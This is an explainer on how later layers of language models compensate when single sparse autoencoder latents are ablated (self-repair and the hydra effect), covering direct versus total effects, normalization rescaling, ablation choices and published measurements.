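# Self-repair and the hydra effect when ablating single sparse autoencoder latents

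## Sparse autoencoder latents, ablation and self-repair

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The units of that dictionary are called latents, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as a particular word or a topic. That response doesn't show that the language model uses the latent. Researchers usually test this by ablation, which means removing the latent during a forward pass (one run of the model on an input) and seeing how the output changes.

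Self-repair distorts this test because when researchers remove part of a language model, later parts often compensate for some of the loss, so the output changes by less than the removed part was contributing. Most measurements of self-repair concern whole layers, attention heads and neurons. Few concern latents, so researchers often have to infer how latents behave from results on the other units.

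### From tokens to logits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It gives every token in its vocabulary a number, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities, so that tokens with higher logits are more probable.

In a transformer, each token position carries a vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads from it and adds its output, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer writes something that cancels it.

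Each layer is either an attention layer or an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention layer consists of heads, which move information between tokens by reading from the residual stream at some positions and writing to it at another. An MLP layer processes each position separately through a large set of neurons. Much of this research uses GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model from OpenAI that has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each.

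After the last layer, a final normalization divides the residual stream by a scale that grows with the stream's magnitude. The unembedding matrix then turns the result into logits. If the normalization scale is held fixed, each logit is a sum of shares, one from each component that wrote to the stream. A component's share is its direct contribution, which excludes any effect the component had by changing the behaviour of later layers.

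### What a latent is

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to use as units for explaining a model's computation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations and Korean text, among other things. One suspected cause is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space.

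A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes an activation f for each latent, which is zero for most latents on most tokens. Its decoder holds one fixed vector d per latent, the decoder direction, and rebuilds x by adding up the directions, each scaled by its latent's activation:

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

The vector b is a constant, and e is the error term, the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training encourages both a small error and few active latents. The dictionaries are large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses one autoencoder of about 16,000 latents for each of a model's 26 layers, 425,984 latents in all, and picks versions with roughly 100 active latents per layer on a token.

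Many papers call latents "features", but Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that people use "feature" for several different ideas, which is a reason to prefer "latent". A direction that is useful for rebuilding activations may not be one that the model's later layers use, and training an autoencoder rewards only its usefulness for rebuilding. As Bricken and colleagues point out, training ignores a direction's effect on the model's output, so that effect can serve as an independent check.

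### Removing one latent

Ablation tests whether a latent has a causal effect, while looking at the texts on which it fires gives only a correlation. A clean ablation leaves everything else at that layer unchanged, including the error term. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes the steps: encode the activation, set the chosen latents to zero, decode, add the original error back, and put the result into the model. Since b, e and the other latents do not change, removing one latent is the same as subtracting f times d from x, which is what Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*

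Keeping the error term is important when measuring the effect of a single latent. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which replacing GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction from 16 million latents reduced its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. A loss that large would hide the effect of any single latent.

Ablating a single latent can have a large effect. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), removing a selected latent moved the logit of the token it most promotes by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.12 for a matched neighbour at the same layer. The selected latents had decoder directions with a recognisable meaning, and each was tested on the text that activates it most, so these effects are probably near the top of the range for single latents.

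Cho and colleagues studied latents tied to a single word, averaging over every position in ordinary web text where a latent was active. In 178 of 208 layer tests, removing these latents lowered the logit of their word significantly more than removing matched controls did. The drops were mostly small, though, with averages of about 0.06 for content nouns and 0.52 for numbers. These figures are total effects, measured with all later layers able to change in response.

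Suppose that a latent directly adds 0.8 to the logit of some token, but when a researcher ablates it, the logit falls by less than 0.2. If nothing after the latent had changed, the logit would have fallen by the full 0.8, so changes downstream must have restored more than 0.6. A researcher who measured only the drop would conclude that the latent hardly matters for this token, even though its direct effect suggests that it is important. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a similar example for an attention head, with a direct effect of 0.5 and a drop of 0.2.

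### How researchers found self-repair

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found self-repair by accident in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 Small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is Mary, the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They measured performance as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. GPT-2 Small averages a difference of 3.56 and gives the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

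They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Three name-mover heads at the end of the circuit attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. Two other late heads, the negative name movers, make the correct name less likely, even in the intact model.

To check for name movers they had missed, Wang and colleagues knocked out all the known ones at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that used unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They searched again for heads that directly influenced the output, found new ones, and named the eight strongest backup name movers. These heads matter little in the intact model but more once the name movers are gone. Four closely resemble the name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the wrong name, and one tracks the subjects of clauses.

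Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so would favor models with backup components.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind named the hydra effect in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They gave a 7-billion-parameter model prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred token with the change in that logit after ablating the layer. For most layers and prompts, ablation did less damage than the direct effect suggests, although one would expect it to do at least as much because it can also disrupt later layers.

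In individual cases, "The Hydra Effect" found that after one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer contributed more. The effect is named after the mythical Hydra, which grew two heads for each one cut off. A footnote concedes that the myth does not quite fit, since sometimes only one head grows and the repair is on average incomplete. The paper also found late MLP layers that push the preferred token down in the intact model, which it calls erasure, and that do so less once an attention layer promoting that token is ablated.

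This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation of self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training itself occasionally breaks parts of a network and so favours networks that can tolerate the loss.

McGrath and colleagues studied only whole layers and left finer units, including directions in activation space, to future work. A latent's decoder direction is one such direction. Rushing and Nanda later found self-repair when ablating single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models, but a head is still a much coarser unit than a latent.

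They also left open whether there is a hydra effect for features as well as for logits. When a layer is ablated, later layers might restore only its direct effect on the logits, or might also rebuild the information it would have passed on. They could not tell from their ablations which of these happens.

### Four readings of a weak ablation

If removing a latent changes the output very little, the model may not have been using it. An autoencoder keeps a direction that helps rebuild activations even if no later component uses it, so a latent can fire reliably on its concept without affecting the output. The latent in the example above is used, because its 0.8 reaches the logit. A direct contribution near zero would not prove disuse, though, since a latent can work entirely through later layers. Disuse is also relative to an output. Cho and colleagues scored each latent on the logit of its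 own word, at positions where the latent was active, and a latent that barely moves that logit may still matter for other predictions.

Ablating a latent may also have little effect because other latents carry the same information. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that autoencoders tend to produce this redundancy. In larger dictionaries, a general latent splits into more selective versions, and some latents represent combinations of properties that overlap with one another. This redundancy preserves the model's behaviour without compensation from later layers. Wang and colleagues illustrate the logic with two identical circuits joined by an OR, where removing either one leaves the answer unchanged.

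But redundancy among latents at the same layer cannot by itself explain the example. Their contributions to a logit add, so if two latents each contribute 0.8, removing one still lowers the total from 1.6 to 0.8. Redundancy does explain why the model's answer stays the same, or why a later layer for which either signal is enough behaves as before.

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an autoencoder on GPT-2 Small doing the indirect object identification (IOI) task and found latents that fire when a particular name is the correct answer. Ablating one of these latents lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average for its own name and barely affected other prompts. Ablating fifteen at once left the model correct on 98% of prompts, from which Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways. It may have them, but accuracy could also have stayed high without them.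 If each latent matters only for its own name, most of the fifteen were irrelevant to any given prompt, and lowering a logit difference of about 3.7 by 0.67 would rarely change the answer.

Cho and colleagues found that, for 96–98% of latents in the LlamaScope family of autoencoders, a word's rank stayed within twice its original value after ablation. They call these latents locally redundant. This stability is not self-repair, because they measured the rank from the residual stream at the layer where the latent was ablated, before any later layer had acted. Either the rest of the activation still promoted the word, or the latent had contributed little to begin with.

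Later layers may also have responded to the ablation, which is the kind of self-repair seen in the hydra effect and backup heads. Researchers have measured it when ablating layers and heads. For latents it is mostly inferred, but the inference is reasonable because later layers receive only the residual stream, which does not indicate whether a head or a latent was ablated.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a response to ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to step in were already opposing the removed signal, in proportion to its strength, and that ablation merely removes this opposition. They call these components counterweights. Their evidence comes from neurons, attention heads and directions taken from the model's weights, not from sparse autoencoder latents.

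Lastly, the final normalization may have rescaled the output. Removing a vector that points the same way as the rest of the residual stream makes the stream shorter. The normalization then divides by a smaller number, so every remaining contribution to the logit grows a little, even though no head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda isolated this effect using a last-layer head in a model where only the normalization comes afterwards. Setting the head's output to zero sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even though the head had been pushing it up. They measured this on a head, but the same arithmetic applies to a latent's decoder direction. A latent that supplies only a small part of the stream will change the scale very little.

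## Measuring a latent's direct and total effect

To tell these readings apart, a researcher first needs to measure two effects for the same latent and token. The direct effect is how much the latent itself adds to the token's logit, and the total effect is how much the logit changes when the latent is ablated. The difference between them is the net response of everything downstream. These definitions come from work on layers and heads, and they also apply to latents because a latent, like a head, accounts for one vector in the sum that makes up the residual stream.

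### Removing the latent

The measurement takes two forward passes over the same text. During the clean pass, the researcher records the activation x at the autoencoder's layer, the latent's activation f that the encoder computes from x, the final normalization scale and the logits. In the second pass the model runs as before up to that layer, where the researcher replaces x with

x′ = x − f d

and lets every later layer run on the result. The text stays fixed throughout, so the ablated model reads the same words even where it would have predicted different ones.

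A latent's effect depends on its activation f and decoder direction d only through their product f d. Some autoencoders have decoder directions of length one and others do not, so the same latent can have an activation of 8 under one convention and 4 under another. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, multiply each activation by the length of the latent's decoder direction, which gives the same value under either convention.

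This subtraction leaves the error term in place. If a researcher instead compares the clean pass with a pass on a reconstruction that lacks the latent, the comparison also includes the effect of removing the error term. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* describes another way to avoid this problem, by running both passes on the reconstruction, one with the latent and one without. The two activations again differ by exactly f d, but the later layers now start from x − e, and because they are nonlinear they may respond differently than they would in the intact model. Subtraction from the original activation is therefore the better choice for studying self-repair. It also allows a simple test of the code, since replacing f with its own value should leave every logit unchanged.

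Removing a latent also differs from removing its direction. *Centered Ablation* (2026) studies directional ablation, which removes the stream's entire component along a unit vector. Decoder directions overlap, so other latents and the error term usually still contribute a component along d after f d is removed. Directional ablation would remove that too, so its effects can be larger or smaller than those of removing the latent.

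### The direct contribution

In many current models the final normalization is RMSNorm. It divides the residual stream by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Write r for the final residual stream, S for its root mean square, G for the gain and w for the unembedding vector of the token in question. The logit is then

logit = w · G r / S

With S held at its clean value, the latent's direct contribution to the centred logit is

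D = f × (w − w̄) · G d / S

Here w̄ is the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary. Subtracting it centres the logits at zero. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, and centring stops such a shift from looking like an effect on one token. GPT-2 and the Pythia models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the residual stream's coordinates before rescaling. For those models, the researcher has to subtract the mean of d's coordinates from each coordinate of d before applying the formula.

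Suppose a latent has an activation of 8, the product (w − w̄) · G d is 1.5, and the clean scale is 15. Then D is 8 × 1.5 / 15 = 0.80.

Computing D for every token in the vocabulary takes only one clean pass and one matrix multiplication, with no ablation.

A latent's D depends on which token it is measured for. McGrath and colleagues measured the logit of the model's preferred token, while Rushing and Nanda used the token that actually came next. Another option for latents is the token that the decoder direction promotes most. Cho and colleagues found that this token was the latent's own top-activating word for 89% of latents tied to a single word, but for only 12% of latents with mixed meanings. This choice nearly guarantees a positive D, but it may pick a token that had no chance of coming next.

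### The total effect and the gap

The total effect is the change in the centred logit between the two passes:

T = logit after ablation − clean logit

Each logit uses the normalization scale of its own pass. If nothing downstream responded, T would equal −D. The net compensation is the amount by which it differs:

C = T + D

The formula C = T + D is the zero-ablation case of Rushing and Nanda's definition for heads, which is the change in the logit minus the change in the component's direct effect. Setting the latent to some other value v removes only part of the direct contribution, so the formula becomes C = T + (1 − v/f) D.

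When D is positive, a positive C means self-repair. A negative C means that the logit fell by more than the latent was directly contributing, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage, because later components do worse without the component. The signs reverse for a latent that pushes a token down. Removing it should raise the logit, and self-repair then shows up as a negative C. Some invented cases:

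| D | T | C | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 | No net response |
| 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.60 | Self-repair |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Overcorrection: the logit rises |
| 0.80 | −1.10 | −0.30 | Downstream breakage |
| −0.80 | 0.30 | −0.50 | Self-repair for a latent that opposes the token |

Overcorrection does occur, as when zeroing a head raised the very logit that the head had been pushing up.

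A researcher can also isolate the downstream response by experiment. In *Successor Heads*, a study of attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) replaced a head's output where it occurs and then restored the original output at the end of the model. The remaining change is the head's indirect effect. For a latent, this means subtracting f d at its layer and adding f d back to the final residual stream. The result will be close to C but not identical, because restoring the vector also restores most of the normalization scale.

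Unlike D, T requires a forward pass for every latent, which Sharkey and colleagues warn can take a prohibitive amount of compute in a large model. Guo and colleagues instead estimate T from a single backward pass, which gives the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Multiplying that gradient by the removed vector approximates T for any latent at that layer. Across four models, the estimate had the right sign in 91–97% of single-latent ablations with a nonzero effect. Because the gradient passes through the later layers, the estimate includes their response to a small change. It can miss a response that appears only when the change is large, so it is better for choosing which latents to ablate than for measuring C.

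### A worked example

In the example of the latent that directly adds 0.8 to a logit but lowers it by less than 0.2 when ablated, suppose the clean logit is 12.0 and the latent's direct effect D is 0.80. After the ablation, later attention layers contribute 0.15 more and later MLPs 0.25 more, both measured at the clean scale. The final scale shrinks from S to S′, with S/S′ = 1.02.

At the clean scale, the contributions change by −0.80 + 0.15 + 0.25 = −0.40 in total. The smaller scale then enlarges everything by 2%, both the original logit and the change. Rushing and Nanda derive the formula for a last-layer head, and with the later layers included it gives

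T = 0.02 × 12.0 + 1.02 × (−0.40) = −0.168

C = −0.168 + 0.80 = 0.632

The logit therefore falls from 12.0 to 11.832. Judged by ablation alone, the latent's effect seems to be about a fifth of its direct effect. Attention and MLPs account for 0.40 of the compensation, and rescaling accounts for the other 0.232.

Rushing and Nanda use a ratio of 1.02 to illustrate how a small change of scale can matter for a head. The ratio for ablating one latent is probably smaller. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed a whole set of latents from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and took away only 5.7% of the stream's length at that layer.

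### Zero, mean or another value

Attention heads write something at nearly every position, so later layers rarely receive a zero output from one. Rushing and Nanda compared replacement values for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Setting the head's output to zero shrank the normalization scale on all of these tokens. Using its mean output did so on 98.75%, and using its output from unrelated text did so on 90.66%. They recommend avoiding zero ablation for this reason.

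The advice does not carry over well to latents, because zero is their usual value. If about 100 of 16,000 latents are active on a token, the average latent is at zero more than 99% of the time, so later layers routinely process activations without it. But they may never have received an activation where the latent is missing and everything else implies that it should be there. For example, it is unusual for a latent for French text to be zero in the middle of a French paragraph.

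Mean ablation works less well. In Guo and colleagues' formula, it changes the stream by (m − f) d at each position, where m is the reference mean. Where the latent is inactive, f is zero, so the ablation adds m d. If a latent fires on one token in a hundred, the ablation would remove it from that token and add it faintly to the other ninety-nine. Taking the mean over just the active positions avoids values near zero, but then the experiment tests whether the latent's exact strength matters, and most of D remains.

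Replacing a sparse latent's value with one from random text usually amounts to zero ablation with occasional noise, because the replacement is nearly always zero. The noise can be considerable for larger units. McGrath and colleagues averaged over replacements from 15 other prompts for each layer and still saw large differences between replacements. For a single head, Gould and colleagues measured the share of its total reduction in the model's loss that came from text where it was continuing a sequence. The choice of ablation made little difference, giving 27% with mean ablation and 30% with values from other text.

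Values from a matched prompt are more informative. If a latent fires on a true statement and the researcher replaces its value with the one from the false version, the change in output reflects the difference between the two statements. Ahmad and colleagues put all these replacements on one scale, where +1 is the component's clean value, −1 is its value on the contrasting prompt, and 0 is the midpoint. For the neurons they studied, zero ablation landed at a different point for each pair of prompts, so the researcher did not control the size of the intervention. Sparse latents often avoid this problem. If a latent is active on the clean prompt and silent on the contrasting one, their formula always puts zero ablation at −1. This follows from the arithmetic, not from an experiment on latents, and it doesn't hold for latents that fire on both prompts.

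### One position or all of them

The comparison of T with D is cleanest when the researcher ablates the latent only at the position where they read the next-token logit. McGrath and colleagues point out that only components at that position have a residual path to the logit. Information from other positions has to pass through an attention head first. Ablating the latent at every position instead therefore changes T but not D. The difference between T and D then includes the effect of losing information that attention would have brought over from earlier tokens, so C no longer measures only the response to the lost direct contribution.

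Ablating a latent everywhere is still the right way to find out whether a prediction depends on it at all. Guo and colleagues ablated latents at every position except the first and measured the log-probability of the answer. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing one latent raised this to 0.403. Removing another, which a feature-importance method had ranked first, barely changed it, even though the removed vector was four times as long. The length of f d is evidently a poor guide to its effect.

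Ablating a latent at one position can also affect predictions at later ones. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports how ablating latents at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small changes the logits at the ablated token and the next 15. The effects were concentrated on an effective 10–14% of these logits, compared with 60% when removing a single coordinate of the residual stream. At the 15 later tokens, the latent's direct effect D is zero and the whole effect travels through attention.

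Researchers who ablate a latent at only one position usually choose the token where it fires most strongly. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) shows that this choice affects the result. Noël trained six autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B from the same starting point, with one training choice different in each, so that a given latent could be matched across all six. Any two of them had a latent's maximum on the same token only 13.9% of the time. When Noël measured each autoencoder at the tokens where its own latents fired most strongly, 7.6% of the variance in effects appeared to come from particular latents having different effects in different autoencoders. At shared tokens, that figure dropped to about zero. On Gemma-3-1B, using shared tokens reduced it from 11.9% to 2.4%.

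These measurements covered total effects but not D. C should have the same problem, though, because D is proportional to the activation at the chosen token and the later layers' response depends on the context there. Measuring only at the maximum also gives an unrepresentatively large D. A random sample of the positions where the latent is active is safer, and a comparison between two autoencoders should use the same positions for both.

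### Logits, differences and losses

C makes sense only if T and D are in the same units, which in practice means logits. A difference between two logits, such as the one Munigety used for the IOI task, works just as well. The researcher subtracts one token's D from the other's and does the same for T. Any shift common to all logits then cancels, which makes centring unnecessary, but so does everything else the two tokens share. For example, if a latent adds 0.8 to both "Mary" and "John", its D for the difference is zero, and later layers could restore both contributions in full but C would not show it.

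A total effect measured as a change in loss can't be compared directly with D, because the loss, the negative log-probability of the correct token, is a nonlinear function of all the logits. Suppose the correct token's logit drops by 0.168, as in the worked example, and no other logit moves. The loss rises by about 0.088 if the token had a probability of 0.5, but by about 0.002 if it had a probability of 0.99. The latent looks nearly fifty times as important in the first case, even though D and the amount of self-repair are the same in both.

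*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example in which the effects of removing two parts of a latent's vector don't sum to the effect of removing the whole. The paper splits each vector into a part along the activations' dominant direction and a part at right angles to it, then removes either part or the whole vector. Summed over the 50 latents with the largest effects in Pythia-70M, removing the whole vector raised the loss by 1.862, while removing the parts separately raised it by 0.028 and 1.961, a total of 1.989. In Llama-3.1-8B, the increases from removing the parts summed to less than the increase from removing the whole. The parts' direct contributions always sum to D, but their total effects need not sum to T, even in logits, because later layers are nonlinear. Measuring effects on the loss adds another nonlinearity.

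Noël uses KL divergence, which measures how much the whole next-token distribution changes. This is useful when the researcher does not know which tokens a latent affects. But KL divergence is never negative, so it cannot distinguish self-repair from breakage. Tiwari and colleagues count how often an ablation flips the model's answer between "True" and "False". Ablating one set of latents flipped 86 of 800 answers from true to false and only 4 the other way. But a flip count misses any change too small to flip the answer, which is the kind of change most single latents will cause.

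Noël found that excluding special tokens, or dividing each effect by the size of the removed vector, could change the sign of a comparison on the same data. Dividing by size is unnecessary here because D already accounts for the size of the latent's output.

### Where the dictionary sits

Autoencoders can be trained on the residual stream or on the output of a single attention or MLP layer, and subtracting a latent's contribution means something different in each case. A latent in the residual stream may combine information from the token embedding and several earlier layers. Its D overlaps with the direct contributions of the heads and neurons that wrote this information, so adding them together counts the overlap twice. A latent in an MLP's output covers only what that MLP wrote. Removing it leaves any earlier copy of the same information in the residual stream, where later layers may still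 use it.

*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) uses a dictionary on an MLP's output. The method subtracts the latent's vector from that output, then rebuilds the residual stream by adding the edited output to the previous stream and the attention output. It measures the change in a later latent's activation and counts a change of at least two standard deviations as large. This measure can reveal effects that never reach the logits, but it has no simple equivalent of D.

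How a layer's output reaches the residual stream also needs checking. In Gemma-2 models, an MLP's output passes through an extra normalization before it joins the stream, and Ahmad and colleagues include this normalization's gain when they calculate what a Gemma neuron writes. A decoder direction from a dictionary trained on activations before that step needs the same gain applied. The architecture also determines which components are downstream of a latent. In most models, a layer's MLP receives the output of that layer's attention, but in Pythia the two run in parallel, so a latent on the attention output has no effect on the MLP in the same layer.

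*Centered Ablation* points out that a change made after the last layer affects the next-token prediction only through the final normalization and the unembedding. For a latent there, C comes only from the normalization's rescaling. If that scale is frozen, C should be zero, and any other value means there is a mistake in the code.

### When the comparison fails

Comparing T with D works best for a latent in the later layers that writes strongly towards the token in question, and works badly for early latents. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had almost no direct effect, but ablating them had large total effects. Cho and colleagues report a similar pattern for latents, where removing one in an early layer disrupts the layers that follow, while removing one in a late layer changes the output directly.

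Suppose an early latent has a D of 0.02 and a T of −0.60. C is then −0.58, which the sign rule classifies as downstream breakage. But the latent may simply have supplied information that later layers use, and removing it would produce the same values. Self-repair may also have offset part of the loss. T might have been −1.00 without it, but we couldn't tell that from D or C.

The same problem is more extreme for latents at other positions. Guo and colleagues compared the gradient estimate of an ablation's effect with a prediction from the final position alone. For 37% of the selected latents in GPT-2, and about 30% in each of two Gemma models, the gradient estimate was appreciable but the final-position prediction was small or zero. Almost all of these latents never fire at the final position, so their D for the next token is exactly zero. In Llama-3.1-8B the share was only 4%, but that figure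 is based on 23 cases.

C is a net figure, even when D is large. In the worked example, the later MLPs have a change of +0.25. One group of neurons could have added 0.25, or some neurons could have added 0.55 while others, which relied on the latent, lost 0.30. Likewise, a C at or near zero could mean that later layers hardly responded or that large responses cancelled. Rushing and Nanda found a good deal of cancellation when they ablated heads. They estimated that about 60% of neurons in the final MLP layer hardly changed, while the other 40% changed by small amounts that mostly offset one another.

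Averages over many contexts can hide just as much, because a latent's total effect varies much less regularly than its direct effect. The pattern of direct contributions across the vocabulary is the same in every context, since context changes only f and S, which scale the whole pattern. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* removed the same latents from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in many contexts, starting from a reconstruction, and found that few of them changed the logits in one consistent direction. Since the direct part cannot change direction, the variation must come from the later layers and the final normalization. This is evidence from latents themselves that the downstream response depends heavily on context, although it does not show how much of that response is compensation.

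Self-repair can also be expressed as a fraction, C/D, which is 0.632/0.80, or 79%, in the worked example. But the ratio becomes meaningless as D approaches zero. A latent with a D of 0.01 and a C of 0.05 is "500% repaired", though both numbers are negligible, and a few cases like this can dominate an average. When Rushing and Nanda averaged the ratios for attention heads over all tokens, the results were absurdly large. They therefore kept only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects and limited each ratio to between 0 and 100%. This gives readable figures, but the limits discard both breakage and overcorrection, and the selected tokens are unrepresentative. The problem is probably worse for latents, since most of them contribute little to most logits. It is safer to report D and C separately in logits, and to calculate a fraction only where D is well above zero.

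## How much of an ablation later layers undo

Later components can undo most of the damage from ablating a whole layer. They usually undo part of the damage from ablating a single attention head, and how much varies from token to token. There are hardly any measurements for single latents.

### Whole layers

McGrath and colleagues tested a 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, an existing dataset of factual statements. For each prompt, they ablated each attention and MLP layer one at a time, replacing its output at the final token with its outputs on other prompts. After each ablation, they recalculated the direct effect of every later layer and added up the changes. They call this sum the compensatory effect, and it serves the same purpose as C.

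For each layer, they then fitted a straight line relating compensation to direct effect across the prompts. The line's slope and the variance it explains are easy to confuse. The slope is how much compensation comes with each extra logit of direct effect. If the line passes through zero with a slope of 0.7, ablating a layer that was adding 2.0 to the logit lowers the logit by only 0.6. The variance explained measures how closely the prompts follow the line, so it would be 100% even with a slope of 0.1 if every prompt fell exactly on the line.

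The line fit best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. That figure measures the fit, not how much of the logit later layers restored. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, which McGrath and colleagues take to mean that ablation still did some damage. They estimate that later layers restored about 70% in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. The 92% is also a poor measure of the hydra effect in its narrow sense, because almost all of the response at layer 23 came from MLPs that were erasing less, and very little from later attention.

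The relationship was weak at both ends of the network. Early layers have almost no direct effect to compensate for, and the last few layers have little after them that could respond. Even in the middle, only a few layers responded. In the two examples that McGrath and colleagues plot, attention layer 20 was the only later attention layer whose contribution changed much.

Partial repair can also change which components look important. Suppose one layer has a direct effect of 2.0 and later layers restore 70% of it, while another has a direct effect of 1.0 and later layers restore 20%. Ablating the first lowers the logit by 0.6 and ablating the second lowers it by 0.8, so the second layer appears more important even though its direct effect is half as large.

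All of these prompts asked for a fact, and the model was fairly small. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) studied a Chinchilla model ten times larger as it chose between the letters A, B, C and D in multiple-choice questions. Lieberum and colleagues found 45 heads and MLPs that together supplied 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. They replaced each component's output with its output on a question that had a different answer, and measured how far the logit of that new answer rose. Total effects followed direct effects "only somewhat", and the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. They had no satisfying explanation, but suggested that later parts of the model may weaken logits that are too strong, and that mixing activations from two prompts may have side effects.

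The shortfall is probably larger than it looks. Lieberum and colleagues measured each logit relative to the average of the four letters, so a component that adds 0.9 to the correct letter must subtract an average of 0.3 from each of the others. Without self-repair, replacing its output should therefore raise the new letter from −0.3 to 0.9. That is a change of 1.2, so the total effects would have been about a third larger than the direct ones.

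*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that make predictions from tables of data rather than text. When the researchers skipped, repeated or swapped layers, performance sometimes dropped sharply at first but largely recovered by the final layer. In one model, TabPFN-2.5, performance usually did not recover after damage to early layers.

### Single attention heads

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads in Pythia-1B, one at a time, on a million tokens of the Pile, the model's training dataset. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. For many heads, the logit of the correct next token fell on average by less than the head's direct effect on it. They found the same pattern in GPT-2, other Pythia models and Llama-7B.

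Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens. On the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, many heads in the later layers showed clear self-repair. The self-repair was incomplete, so ablating a head typically still caused a small but noticeable drop.

In Rushing and Nanda's data, self-repair varied widely between heads in the same layer and between tokens for the same head, so no single percentage describes how much of a late head's direct effect later components repair. They plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads showed self-repair on average, though the amount varied greatly between tokens. For the other two, the direct effect had no clear relationship with the change in the logit. One of these had large direct effects, which suggests that later components may repair its loss almost completely. On some tokens, later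 components overcorrected.

This is much messier than the straight line at layer 23. Rushing and Nanda had expected a smaller ablation to produce a cleaner response, because removing an entire layer is a drastic change. The difference in text may be part of the reason, since the Counterfact prompts all have a similar form while the Pile includes text as varied as code and court opinions. Ablating a whole layer also averages over the differences between its heads.

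Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than it might seem, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out when repair hides much of their effect. Borderline components may still end up on the wrong side of the cutoff, so the argument applies less well to latents, many of which are borderline. Cho and colleagues found an average drop of only about 0.06 for latents tied to content nouns. If later layers had restored 70% of the loss, the direct contribution would have been 0.2, but nobody has checked whether they did.

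### What researchers have measured on latents

No one appears to have published both D and T for a broad sample of single latents, but several studies from 2024 to 2026 come close in different ways.

Some papers report only total effects. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* gives these by layer for latents whose decoder directions promote a recognisable group of tokens. In Gemma-2-9B, removing such a latent changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 1.4 in layers 5 to 25. The median rose to 2.1 at layer 30, 3.5 at layer 35 and 7.1 at layer 40. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median rose from 1.2 at layer 16 to 4.6 at layer 30.

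This pattern would be expected if late latents undergo less self-repair because fewer layers follow them, but it could also arise if late latents write more strongly towards their tokens. Measuring direct contributions could separate these explanations, which total effects alone can't do. The researchers had already projected each decoder direction onto the vocabulary, so they would only also need the latent's activation and the model's normalization scale.

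*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* covers nine models but measures the change in loss, which cannot be compared with D. Removing one latent raised the loss by an average of 0.11 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.016 in Gemma-2-2B, across the 50 latents with the largest effects.

Other studies compare direct contributions with the effects of ablation, but at points where little or no computation follows. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) does this for latents that describe the final state of two small Qwen models. The direct contribution explained 89% of the variance in the drop measured after ablation in one model and 83% in the other. But the drops were larger than the contributions, by a factor of about 1.66 in the first model and 1.34 in the second. There were no later layers to cause this difference, but the study used directional ablation, which also removed parts of other latents.

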